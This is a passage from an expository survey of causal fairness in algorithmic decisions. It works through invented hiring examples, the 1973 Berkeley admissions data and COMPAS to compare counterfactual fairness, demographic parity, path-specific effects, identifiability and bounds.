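The training equation at the invented firm, M = A + U₁, has this form. Suppose a predictor awards ten points for each unit of U₁. A woman with three years of training gets 30 points, and a man with three years gets 20, since his U₁ is 2. With a = 1 and a′ = 0, the formula gives 10 × (0 − 1) = −10, and an auditor could report that being a man lowers a score by ten points. Yet no man would have scored higher as a woman. The man with three years of training would have had two as a woman, but his U₁ would still have been 2 and his score 20.

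The auditor is wrong to hold training fixed after changing sex, because sex causes training in this model. Changing a person's sex changes their training, so the people with three years of training under one setting are not the same people who have three years under the other. As Loftus and colleagues put it, no single individual keeps X (here, training) fixed as A (here, sex) varies. Selecting on age would not cause this problem, because sex does not cause age.

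The fourth rung of the ladder also involves people with the same observed traits, and the formulas look much alike:

- E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] selects people by the X they have after A is set to a. Changing a changes who is selected.
- E[Ŷ(a) | A = a₀, X = x] selects people by their actual A and X, and then works out their predictions with A set to a. Changing a leaves the selection as it was.

The second version correctly gives zero in this example. The results are reversed for a predictor that uses X directly, Ŷ = λX. It gives equal predictions to people with equal X, so the first comparison finds no difference. The second does find one, because changing a person's A from a to a′ also changes their X, which shifts their prediction by λ(a′ − a). An employer who says "same qualifications, same treatment" is using the first comparison, and a rejected applicant who says she would have had better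 qualifications as a man is using the second.

### What an average of zero leaves open

If A makes no difference to any individual, every weighted average of individual effects is zero, on every rung. Averages can also be zero when A does affect individuals, as both the start-up and the coin show. A nonzero average proves that A affects somebody, and it also gives a minimum for how many people A affects. Each individual effect on a yes-or-no decision is at most 1, so an average of 40 percentage points means A changes the decision for at least 40% of people.

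The converse does hold if the effects all point the same way. At the invented firm, being a man never prevents anyone from being hired, so the effects cannot cancel out. An average effect of zero there would mean that sex affected no one, and the actual average of 40 points means that sex decides the outcome for 40% of applicants. An analyst who treats the average effect as the share of people affected is assuming that all the effects point the same way, which the analyst cannot confirm from the average alone.

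### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same. If they are right, much of the causal apparatus is unnecessary. Silva wrote his 2024 note largely to refute their argument.

One direction of the claim is sound under a clear condition. Take a counterfactually fair predictor and average the definition over all the files x of people with A = a. This gives

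P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

The left-hand side is the rate observed in group a, and the right-hand side is the rate the same people would have if A were a′. If nothing confounds A, the two groups have the same mix of unobserved factors, so the right-hand side is also the rate observed in group a′. The groups' rates are then equal, which is demographic parity.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for models of the Berkeley case without confounding, and concludes that a valid statistical test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness in those models. If the admission rates differ, counterfactual fairness fails. Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes in 1973, so on this reasoning the admissions process was not counterfactually fair. But departments admitted men and women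 at about the same rates, and much of the dispute is about whether an effect that occurs through the choice of department should count.

With confounding, counterfactual fairness no longer implies demographic parity. The earlier rule of hiring everyone over forty is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but it selects a much larger share of the men than of the women. Rosenblatt and Witter avoid such cases by requiring the latent variables to be independent of A. They defend this partly on moral grounds, arguing that latent variables represent a person's worthiness, which should not depend on race or gender. That may be a good principle for choosing what to reward, but age and sex can still be associated in an applicant pool.

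A predictor built on U can also violate parity when a person's file doesn't determine U. Kusner and colleagues' lemma on parity requires A and X to determine the background variables that the predictor uses. In the earlier example, all men but only talented women pass a test. A predictor that reports expected talent gives half the women 1, the other half 0, and every man 1/2. Men and women have the same average score, but a school that admits everyone above 0.6 would take half the women and none of the men.

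The converse claim, from parity to counterfactual fairness, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, define the latent variable u as its prediction, and define a new predictor that returns u. Parity makes u independent of A, and a predictor that returns u does not change when A changes. They call the modification trivial, and they acknowledge a theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that a predictor with parity can fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their own result applies when the analyst can choose the causal model.

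Silva objects that this freedom makes the result meaningless. A counterfactual depends on the actual causes of a person's grades or income, and calling a number u does not make it one of those causes. At the invented firm, where U₁ is independent of sex, a manager could hire only the women with U₁ of 3 or 4 and only the men with U₁ of 0 or 1. The firm would hire 40% of each sex and so satisfy parity, but four people in five would get the opposite decision if their sex were different. Relabelling the manager's decisions as a latent trait would not change any of these outcomes.

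Silva's own counterexample is less contrived. Each person has two potential scores, X₀ and X₁, one for each value of A. Both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ between them. The predictor measures how far a person's actual score lies above the average for that person's group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

The prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. A woman two standard deviations above the women's average has a prediction of 2. If she were a man, her prediction would have mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores as a woman and as a man. If ρ is 1, her prediction as a man is certain to be 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, her prediction as a man would average only 1 and could vary widely. Nobody has both scores, so no data on scores can reveal ρ. Silva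 concludes that for any useful predictor with parity, an opponent can describe a world that fits all the data but makes the predictor unfair.

This predictor closely resembles one of the simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend, which rescales each group's predictions to a common mean and spread. They report that two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed across several datasets. The comparison is weakened by their version of one existing algorithm, which was meant to use only variables that A does not cause but instead uses every variable except A. Silva points out that this is fairness through unawareness. The simple methods also have the advantage of keeping people within each group in their original order, which the existing algorithms often scramble.

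Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a middle position. They ask which group measure, if any, matches counterfactual fairness, and find that it depends on how the data came about. They make three assumptions:

- Nothing confounds A.
- A and the outcome Y are associated only because of how the data were recorded or selected, so intervening on A would not change Y.
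- No causal effects happen to cancel exactly, an assumption known as faithfulness.

In the first setting, race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one, so the label in the data is a distorted measure of the true outcome. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. In the second setting, both A and the outcome affect who enters the data. For example, patients get laboratory tests partly because they are ill and partly because of their social status, and the data contain only patients with tests. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same outcome. Demographic parity would be the wrong test because selection has left the recorded groups with different rates of illness. In the third setting, A and the predictors affect who enters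 the data, as when a bank has records only of its own customers. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of the outcome in each group.

The inference from parity back to counterfactual fairness depends on the faithfulness assumption. This assumption excludes the coin, the perverse manager and Silva's standardised scores, since in each of them A affects the predictions or decisions but the effects cancel in the group rates. The assumption is reasonable for processes that nobody has tuned, because exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. It is less reasonable for a predictor trained to satisfy parity, because the training adjusts the predictor's coefficients until the group rates match. Anthis and Veitch propose using tools for group fairness to enforce counterfactual fairness, but those tools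 can produce the cancellation that their theorem assumes does not occur.

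## Separating fair from unfair causal paths

In 1973, Berkeley's admission rate was about ten percentage points higher for men than for women, but the gap largely disappears within departments, which made their own admissions decisions. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues, who analysed the records in 1975, traced the gap to women applying more often to departments that rejected most applicants. One of the six largest departments admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants, but only 108 women applied there, compared with 825 men. Another admitted 7% of the 341 women and 6% of the 373 men who applied.

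Counterfactual fairness counts the effect of sex on where people applied, so Berkeley fails the test even if no department considered sex. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) disagree with this verdict in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. They describe the effect of gender through department choice as not unfair and define a test that excludes it. Bickel and his colleagues also cleared the admissions committees, but they were less comfortable with how sex affected where people applied. In a passage that Loftus and colleagues quote, they wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education toward fields" that were crowded and poorly funded and often led to worse jobs.

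### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl proposed a thought experiment in which every woman who applied to Berkeley keeps her choice of department but ticks the box for "male". Since the choices of department stay the same, any change in the women's admission rate would have to come from how the departments treated an applicant's sex.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write the general idea as Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome if A were a and the mediator M had the value it would have taken if A were a′. This is a nested counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, M(a′). For a decision, D replaces Y.

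When a and a′ differ, the description doesn't fit any real person. Nabi and Shpitser use smoking to show that mixing the two values can still make sense. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Suppose that only the smoke causes lung cancer, and that a researcher wants to measure the effect of smoking on general health that doesn't go through cancer. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. The altered application form in the Berkeley example creates a similar mixture.

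With 0 for women and 1 for men, the two effects are

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Adding the two effects cancels Y(1, M(0)) and leaves the total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Both definitions work for one person by fixing u and for a group by averaging.

If all the invented firm's applicants were women, it would hire 30% of them. If it gave them the extra point it gives men, but they kept the training they would have had as women, it would hire 50%. If they also had the training they would have had as men, it would hire 70%. The total effect is therefore 40 percentage points, with 20 coming directly from the extra point and 20 indirectly through training.

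The auditor calculated D(1, M(0)) for the rejected applicant with three years of training by changing only the entry for sex in her file. Her score rose from 3 to 4, one short of the threshold. Her direct effect is therefore 0 and her indirect effect is 1, which seems to show that her training caused the rejection. If we instead gave her a man's training first and a man's treatment second, her score would again rise to 4 and then to 5, but the firm's treatment would seem decisive. She needed both points, and under the formulas the whole effect is assigned to whichever change comes second. The average direct and indirect effects at this firm are both 20 in either order, but for every person whose result changes, the order determines which route the effect is assigned to.

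The choice of order depends partly on what the complaint is about. Nabi and Shpitser cite a 1996 American appeals court opinion in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". They read this as a comparison between D(1, M(0)) and the actual decision. Researchers have the same aim when they send employers identical CVs under white-sounding and Black-sounding names, using the name as a proxy for race.

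### A construction job with two mediators

A causal path from the protected attribute to the decision often passes through one mediator but not another. Nabi and Shpitser describe a construction agency that considers an applicant's number of children (M) and strength test result (W). They think that gender should not influence the decision directly or through the number of children, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. They accept the influence of the strength test because the work is physically demanding.

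Their graph has arrows from gender to children, to the test and to the decision, from children to both the test and the decision, and from the test to the decision. That makes four routes. To put numbers on them, suppose that the agency counts children living with the applicant. One woman has two, and as a man she would have had one. Her equations are

M = 2 − A

W = 40 + 10A − M

Score = W − 3M + 4A

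She scores 38 on the strength test and 38 − 6 = 32 overall. As a man, she would have scored 49 on the test and 49 − 3 + 4 = 50 overall. The total effect of 18 points splits as follows.

| Route from sex to the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 4 |
| Through children | 3 |
| Through children and then the strength test | 1 |
| Through the strength test alone | 10 |

A path-specific effect is the effect of changing A along chosen routes while the others behave as if A were unchanged. If the first three routes are impermissible, the arrow from sex to the strength test must keep its old value of 0, and all the other arrows out of sex get the new value of 1. The required counterfactual is

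D(1, M(1), W(0, M(1)))

Her strength test would then be 40 + 0 − 1 = 39 and her score 39 − 3 + 4 = 40, which is 8 points above her actual score. If the pass mark were 45, she would have got the job as a man, but the impermissible routes would not account for her rejection, because 40 is still too low. They would account for it if the pass mark were 38. Nabi and Shpitser's printed formula for this example follows only the route through the strength test, which is the one they accept.

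The third route is the hardest to judge. If looking after children leaves her less time to train, she really is a little weaker on the building site, and the agency could say it cares about strength whatever the cause. She could answer that the agency is still penalising her for having children. In a model like this one, Chiappa and Gillam agree with her, because they treat an unfair influence on one variable as still unfair when it passes through to later variables.

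### Opposite effects in one workforce

The following model, also invented, concerns a company's sales staff:

M = 50 + 10A

Y = 0.5M + 5AU

M is hours of product training and Y is monthly commission in hundreds of dollars. Half the staff work in territories where customers buy more from men (U = +1), and half in territories where they buy less from men (U = −1). Sex does not affect which territory a person works in.

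Anyone in the company would have 50 hours of training and earn 25 if they were a woman. If customers treated the same person as a man but their training stayed at 50 hours, they would earn Y(1, M(0)) = 25 + 5U. If they also had a man's training, they would earn 30 + 5U. The direct effect is therefore 5U and the indirect effect is 5.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
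| Half the staff (U = +1) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Half the staff (U = −1) | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Customers' attitudes to men make a difference of $500 a month to the commission of every person in the company, but an analyst who looked only at the averages would conclude that sex affects commission only through training.

Looking at individuals helps only if the analyst also separates the causal paths. A woman in the second kind of territory earns $2,500. As a man, she would gain $500 through training and lose $500 through customers, so the total effect of her sex on her pay is zero. A man in the same territory could fairly complain about the customers, even though he would earn no more as a woman.

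Similarly, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* points out that an average direct effect can be zero because one department favours men and another favours women. In Berkeley's six largest departments, the men's overall admission rate was about 14 points above the women's. If nothing else influenced both the choice of department and admission, giving the women the men's admission rate in each department they chose would have changed their overall rate by about a tenth of a point at most. Yet the women's admission rate was 20 points higher than the men's in one department, and the men's was three or four points higher in two others, though these smaller gaps could be due to chance.

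The average direct effect also depends on whose choices of department the analyst keeps. It is close to zero for the women's choices but clearly in women's favour for the men's. So many men applied to the department that favoured women that, on the same assumption, the men would have gained more than seven points by ticking "female". A single figure for the direct effect of sex at Berkeley would hide this difference. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* instead requires the effect to be zero in every department, with the department held fixed by intervention. An effect defined this way is called a controlled direct effect, while the nested version, in which each person keeps their own value of the mediator, is called a natural direct effect.

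The statistician William Kruskal objected to comparing admission rates within departments because some unrecorded factor, such as state of residence, might influence both which department an applicant chooses and whether they get in. Technical preparation could be another such factor. If the few women who applied to a technical department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would mean that the department held women to a higher standard. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such a factor and concludes that the data are not enough to determine whether the departments were fair.

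### Tests for persons and tests for groups

Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction or decision be the same had A been different along the impermissible routes only. With one mediator and an impermissible direct route, the condition is

P(Ŷ(a′, M(a)) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, M(a)) = y | X = x, A = a)

The right side is the prediction for the person as she is. On the left side, A changes but the mediator keeps the value already in her file, M(a). A program that never uses A, directly or through anything outside the file, passes automatically. An employer who argues "same qualifications, same treatment" therefore has a good defence if sex influences the qualifications only in permissible ways. The defence fails in the red-car example because the insurer has no comparable reason to accept the path through a preference for red cars.

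Kusner and colleagues put a version of this test in an appendix to their 2017 paper. The analyst holds every variable that lies on no impermissible path at its recorded value, changes A, and recomputes the rest. This works for Berkeley but not for the construction job, where the strength test lies on an impermissible path, the one through children. The analyst therefore has to recompute the strength test entirely, including the permissible effect of sex on strength, and the applicant's gap comes out as 18 points instead of 8. Chiappa and Gillam's version uses nested counterfactuals, which let a variable respond to one of its causes and not to another. Loftus and colleagues later adopted the same approach. In their example, gender influences an applicant's source of funding both directly and through her choice of department, and only the influence through department is permissible.

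Nabi and Shpitser require the average effect along the impermissible paths to fall between a chosen lower and upper limit. If both limits are zero, the prediction is linear, and only the direct path is impermissible, this amounts to dropping A from the regression, which also removes the direct effect for each person. In other models, the average effect can be zero while individual effects remain.

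An analyst therefore chooses separately which paths to count and whose effects to average. *PC-Fairness* (2019) combines both choices in one definition, with a set of paths π and a description O of the people concerned. If π contains every path and O is a person's whole file, the result is counterfactual fairness. If O is empty, the effect is averaged over everyone. The framework also revealed that nobody had yet studied indirect discrimination against a particular individual. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise treat counterfactual fairness as the case where every path counts, and Carey and Wu classify several other tests in the same way.

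The table applies the four combinations to the sales staff under two assumptions. The first is that a manager knows everyone's territory and predicts commission from the two equations, so Ŷ always equals Y. The second is that only the direct route is impermissible.

| | Every path counts | Only impermissible paths count |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person** | Counterfactual fairness: half the staff have an effect of 10 and half have none, so the predictor fails | Path-specific counterfactual fairness: everyone has an effect of 5 or −5, so the predictor fails |
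| **The average** | Zero average total effect: the average is 5, so the predictor fails | Nabi and Shpitser's constraint, with both limits at zero: the average is 0, so the predictor passes |

Averaging makes either test easier to pass, but counting only some paths can make it easier or harder. The woman whose two effects cancel passes the test for counterfactual fairness, which counts every path, but fails the path-specific test. If the company had no prejudiced customers, training would be the only path, and everyone would fail the test for counterfactual fairness but pass the path-specific one.

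### Who decides which paths are permissible

None of these formulas determines which paths belong in π. Nabi and Shpitser think this choice depends on the domain, and they take human intuition as the gold standard. For example, a fitness test that is reasonable for a construction job would be hard to defend for an accounting job.

Employers often defend a requirement by arguing that the job needs it, a defense American law calls business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company's requirement of a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, which excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. The graph has the same shape as Berkeley's, with an attribute, a mediator and a decision. The court found that the company had not shown that the work required a diploma, so the effect through the mediator counted against the company, whereas in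 the Berkeley case it helped to clear the committees.

Researchers also disagree about risk scores for criminal defendants. Nabi and Shpitser assume, for illustration, that a model may use prior convictions to predict reoffending even if race influences those convictions. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that police patrols concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, often ones where many residents are poor and not white. Arrest records then partly reflect where the police patrol. If that makes the path through a criminal record unfair, a model that removes only the direct effect of race still includes the unfair effect through the record.

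Judging every path is laborious. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) propose labelling variables instead. They call a variable resolving if A influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A path from A to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until somebody justifies it. If there are no resolving variables, this criterion forbids every causal path from A to the decision, as counterfactual fairness in effect does.

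Labeling variables takes less work than judging each path, but the labels can't distinguish between paths that pass through the same variable. Calling the strength test a resolving variable treats every path through it as fair, including the one that begins with children. An agency that wanted to accept the test but reject that path would have to judge the paths individually.

From what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that A influences, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home, and that should not affect the prediction. Suppose that P is a number describing an applicant's name and X is work experience. Employers have responded to the name in the past, so it influences experience:

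X = αA + βP + N

R = λ₁P + λ₂X

N stands for the other causes of experience, and R is the prediction. Setting P to a value p and substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N)

The name has no effect on the prediction if the first bracket is zero, which means λ₁ = −λ₂β. The predictor is then λ₂(X − βP), which uses the name to subtract the name's effect on the applicant's experience. Deleting the name from the file would leave that effect in the prediction, for the same reason that the insurer could not make its prices fair by ignoring race. The prediction still includes the influence of A on experience through α, and a sceptic would want a reason for keeping it.

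Under the sceptic's rule, an employer has to justify each mediator it wants to use, while under the benevolent rule, somebody else has to identify the proxies. Since the employer usually knows far more about what the job requires, the sceptic's rule gives the task to the better-informed party. However, it can also exclude useful qualifications only because nobody has studied them.

### When a free choice is not free

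The case for accepting the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through department choice is that applicants choose freely. Kusner and colleagues argue that if applicants control which course they apply for, free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led men and women to choose differently. They add that if sex affects admission only in this way, one could say sex need not be a protected attribute there at all.

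Loftus and colleagues, the same four authors, were more cautious a year later. They call the free-will assumption a judgement that many analysts would share, but add that outside influences affect applicants' choices. Women applying in 1973 had no control over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of women in some professions. On this view, department choice passes on an earlier injustice, and using a test that treats the choice as fair means accepting that injustice.

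One reply is that the admissions committee did not cause any of this. Chiappa and Isaac distinguish the college's responsibility from society's, and say that the same causal path can be fair with respect to one and unfair with respect to the other. This helps explain how Bickel and his colleagues could clear the committees and still deplore the result. But a university may be responsible for some of what happens before an application arrives, for example if a department put women off applying by treating its female students badly. Chiappa and Isaac also consider a college that lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer. The arrow from department to admission is then unfair, even if applicants chose their departments freely.

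Another reply is to draw a more detailed graph. If some women avoided a department because the subject bored them and others because of its reputation, an analyst could put interest and reputation between sex and department choice and judge the two paths separately. Chiappa and Isaac mention that a path may be only partly fair, though they leave this case aside for simplicity. But Berkeley recorded neither people's interests nor what they had heard about the departments. Interest can also have causes of its own, so the same dispute may arise over whether the path from sex to interest is fair.

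If we accept the objection and treat the path through department choice as unfair, an admissions committee can no longer pass the test just by ignoring sex. The test compares a woman with the man she would have been, who might have applied to a department that was easier to get into. To pass, a department would have to give her credit for an application she never made. The university has simpler options, because it decides how many places to fund in each department. If each applicant had the same chance of admission in every department, the choice of department would no longer affect admission, whatever the reasons for women's choices.

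## What data can and cannot settle

Every effect in the invented examples was calculated from known equations. An analyst at a real firm has records of past decisions instead, and must work out which effects can be estimated from them. An effect is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. More records do not help with an unidentified effect, because two models can fit all the data the firm could collect equally well and still imply different values for the effect.

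The average total effect is the easiest case. An analyst can get each of its two hiring rates from the adjustment formula:

P(D(a) = 1) = Σ P(D = 1 | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all z. It rests on three assumptions.

- **Consistency.** The decision a woman actually receives is the one she would receive if we set her sex to female.
- **No hidden confounding of A.** Among people of the same age, sex is unrelated to how they would fare as men or as women.
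- **Overlap.** Every age group contains both men and women.

With these, the regulator can get the earlier rates of 70% and 30% from the firm's records, without knowing how it scores anyone.

An example from Nabi and Shpitser shows how much raw hiring rates can mislead. Some American states forbid employers to hold a past conviction against applicants. In the example's made-up data, 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. Employers hire 6% of the men with a conviction and 20% of those without, and 1% of the women with a conviction and 5% of those without. Overall, people with convictions are hired slightly more often, at 5.95% against 5.15%, because nearly all of them are men, whom employers hire more often. After adjustment for gender, the rates are 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without, which shows a strong preference for people without convictions.

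### The mediation formula

For the average direct effect, the analyst compares men and women who have the same training and age, then averages the differences over the training that women have:

Σ [P(D = 1 | A = 1, m, z) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, m, z)] P(m | A = 0, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over all m and z. This is Pearl's mediation formula. It needs the three assumptions above, extended to cover training as well as the decision, and two more.

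- **No hidden confounding of the mediator.** Among people of the same sex and age, nothing unrecorded influences both training and the decision.
- **Cross-world independence.** Among people of the same age, the training a person would have had as a woman says nothing about how the firm would treat that person as a man with any given amount of training.

Here are the invented firm's hiring rates by training. Each row contains a fifth of the women in each age group.

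| Years of training | Women under forty | Men under forty | Women over forty | Men over forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no such men | 0% | no such men |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last four rows contribute (0 + 0 + 50 + 50)/5 = 20 points for applicants under forty, and also 20 points for older applicants. This matches the direct effect in the equations only if the firm would never hire a man with no training. The records contain no men without training, so overlap fails, and the data alone are consistent with any direct effect from 20 to 40 points. Assuming that extra training never hurts an applicant narrows the range to 20 to 25 points.

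### Two worlds at once

Cross-world independence is an unusual assumption because it concerns how the training a person would have had as a woman relates to the treatment the same person would have received as a man. Data cannot test it, since no one can be observed in both situations.

Suppose a different firm hires no women, and hires a man only if his training, practical or theoretical, suits his temperament. There are two temperaments, which are equally common. Men get their training by lottery, so half of them get the kind that suits them. Half of the women also have each kind of training, but the records do not show why each woman got the kind she did.

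If women choose the training that suits them, a firm that treated them as men and left their training alone would hire them all, and the direct effect is 100 points. If schools push every woman into training that doesn't suit her, the firm would hire none of them, and the effect is zero. If women's training is unrelated to their temperament, the effect is 50 points. The mediation formula gives 50 points in all three cases because the records are the same. An experiment that assigned both sex and training at random would not distinguish the cases either.

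Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, therefore class the natural direct effect as a quantity that a randomised experiment cannot generally identify. The controlled direct effect, which fixes training at a chosen level for everyone, avoids this problem, though they warn that it answers a different question and makes sense only if someone could set the mediator. Cross-world independence holds at the original invented firm because U₁ and U₂ are independent, but anyone who assumes it in a real case has to argue for it.

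### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects remain out of reach even without hidden confounding. Take the construction agency again, where the number of children (M) influences the decision both directly and through the strength test (W). Suppose a court objects to the agency counting children against an applicant, but accepts whatever effect children have on her strength. The effect at issue then runs from sex to children to the decision and skips the test. For a woman, the required counterfactual is

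D(0, M(1), W(0, M(0)))

The number of children appears twice with different values, because the decision has to respond to the number she would have had as a man, while the test responds to the number she has as a woman. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because it takes different values on different paths. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives the general rule that a counterfactual that needs both versions of a variable in this way is not identified. The calculation requires knowing how M(0) and M(1) are related in the same person, and even complete census records of men's and women's children do not contain that information.

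The earlier equations gave this path three points because they specified that the applicant would have had one fewer child as a man. Without such an equation, the practical solution is to judge both paths through children the same way. The counterfactual then contains only M(1), which removes the conflict at the witness.

Hidden common causes can also prevent identification, such as an unrecorded factor that influences both the strength test and the decision. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause or a good proxy for it, switching to a larger set of paths whose effect is identified, or settling for bounds. Using the larger set limits discrimination only if all its paths affect the decision in the same direction, since otherwise a large unfair effect could be offset by others and leave a small total. They reject another remedy from earlier work, deleting arrows from the graph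 until the effect becomes identified, as "redefining success".

### How far down the ladder the data reach

Plečko and Bareinboim use a standard model in which A and the background traits Z may share hidden causes but nothing else is confounded. They prove that under this model, the data identify effects averaged over the population, over one protected group, or over people with the same background traits. The data generally don't identify effects for people who share a mediator value or an outcome, or effects on one person. The result for people with the same background traits doesn't hold in every model. Malinsky and colleagues give a graph with hidden variables in which the data identify the distribution behind an average direct effect, but not the same distribution among people with a given background trait.

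Mediators make counterfactual predictions hard to identify because they carry information about the person that must be transferred to the counterfactual world. Wu, Zhang and Wu (*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, 2019) prove that without hidden confounding, the counterfactual prediction for a given profile is unidentified exactly when the profile includes a mediator, as nearly every job application does.

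The equation M = A + U₁ implies that the rejected applicant with three years of training would have had four years as a man, and that the firm would have hired her. An alternative rule reverses everyone's position, so that a person with U₁ years as a woman would have 5 − U₁ years as a man. Women would still have zero to four years and men one to five, all equally likely, so the records and the results of any experiment that sets sex would be the same. But under this rule the applicant would have had only two years as a man, for a score of 3, and the firm would still have rejected her. Such a reversal is sociologically far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how careers develop, which hiring rates cannot provide.

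### How many decisions flip

Let p₁ be the acceptance rate with A set to 1 and p₀ the rate with A set to 0. Let q be the unknown share of people whom the firm would accept either way. Then p₁ − q would get the job only under A = 1, and p₀ − q only under A = 0, so the share whose decision flips is

p₁ + p₀ − 2q

The share q cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, and it cannot be less than p₁ + p₀ − 1 or less than zero. Putting in these limits gives

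|p₁ − p₀| ≤ share flipped ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀)

If the rates are 60% and 50%, the attribute could decide the outcome for anywhere from 10% to 90% of people. If both rates are 50%, the range is 0% to 100%, so the coin could reverse every decision without changing the average.

The lower limit is exact if no one would succeed only under the value of A with the lower success rate, an assumption called monotonicity. A milder assumption is that people who would succeed under one value of A are at least as likely as others to succeed under the other. That makes q at least p₁p₀ and lowers the upper limit from 90% to 50%. Wu and Wang report that assuming a positive association is often reasonable and can tighten such limits a great deal.

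Background traits also help narrow the range. At the invented firm the overall rates are 70% and 30%, so the flipped share could be anything from 40% to 100%. Within each age group, the limits are 40% and 60%. The original equations give 40% and the reversed rule gives 60%. Under the reversed rule, a tenth of applicants lose a job because they are men. Each end of the narrower range therefore comes from a model that fits all the data.

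The same uncertainty applies to single paths. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives the tightest limits on the share of people whom a treatment harms directly and the share it harms through a mediator. In one example, half the population loses through the direct path and gains the same amount through the mediator, while the other half does the opposite. Each path harms half the people although nobody is worse off overall, and a randomised trial would not identify either share.

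### Narrowing the range

Wu, Zhang and Wu bound the counterfactual for a given file by replacing the unknown mediator value with the most and least favourable ones. For example, suppose a firm never hires women over forty with one year of training, but hires at least half of the men over forty at every level of training in its records. Whatever training such a woman would have had as a man, her sex lowers her chance of being hired by between 50 and 100 percentage points, so the firm fails the test for her. For a woman under forty with three years of training, the hiring rates for men of her age group range from 0% to 100%, so the test is undecided. *PC-Fairness* extends the approach to path-specific effects by searching all models that fit the data for the largest and smallest effects.

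The original method takes the causal graph as given. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* instead learns the graph from data and background knowledge, then samples thousands of models that fit both. It applies this approach to COMPAS, counting a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. The paper attributes the whole gap to spurious paths, with a 95% interval of 23 to 28 points, and reports direct and indirect effects of race of exactly zero.

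Those zeros are suspect because the learned graph has no causal path from race to the score, so no sampled model could have produced anything else. Nabi and Shpitser analyzed the same defendants using a graph with arrows from race to prior convictions and to the score. They estimated that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk label would have been 2.1 times as high if he had been Black and his prior record had stayed the same. The two analyses differ in other ways too, but the choice of arrows alone determines whether a direct effect can appear. *Causal Humility* (2026) cites further work in which choices about causal structure changed the results of path-specific fairness analyses.

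The effects of sex and age vary with the defendants' records. Women facing a misdemeanour charge with at most two prior offences would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score had they been men. Women facing a felony charge with more than two prior offences would have been between 2 and 41 points less likely. Defendants over thirty would have been more likely to get a high score through the direct path had they been younger, while some younger defendants with longer records would have been more likely to get one had they been older.

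These intervals are also weaker than the bounds above. A 95% interval leaves out some models that fit the data, and which ones depends partly on the analyst's prior probabilities. More data would not remove that dependence. The smallest and largest sampled values come closer to true bounds.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The bounds so far hold only if the recorded traits account for all confounding. Sensitivity analysis relaxes this assumption by degrees. Suppose a firm's hiring rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women of the same age, and a defence expert suggests that an unrecorded trait explains the gap. If the trait raises anyone's chance of being hired by s and is more common among men by g, it produces a gap of s × g. A trait that raises the chance by 50 points would have to be 40 points more common among men to explain the whole gap. The court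 can ask whether any such trait is plausible.

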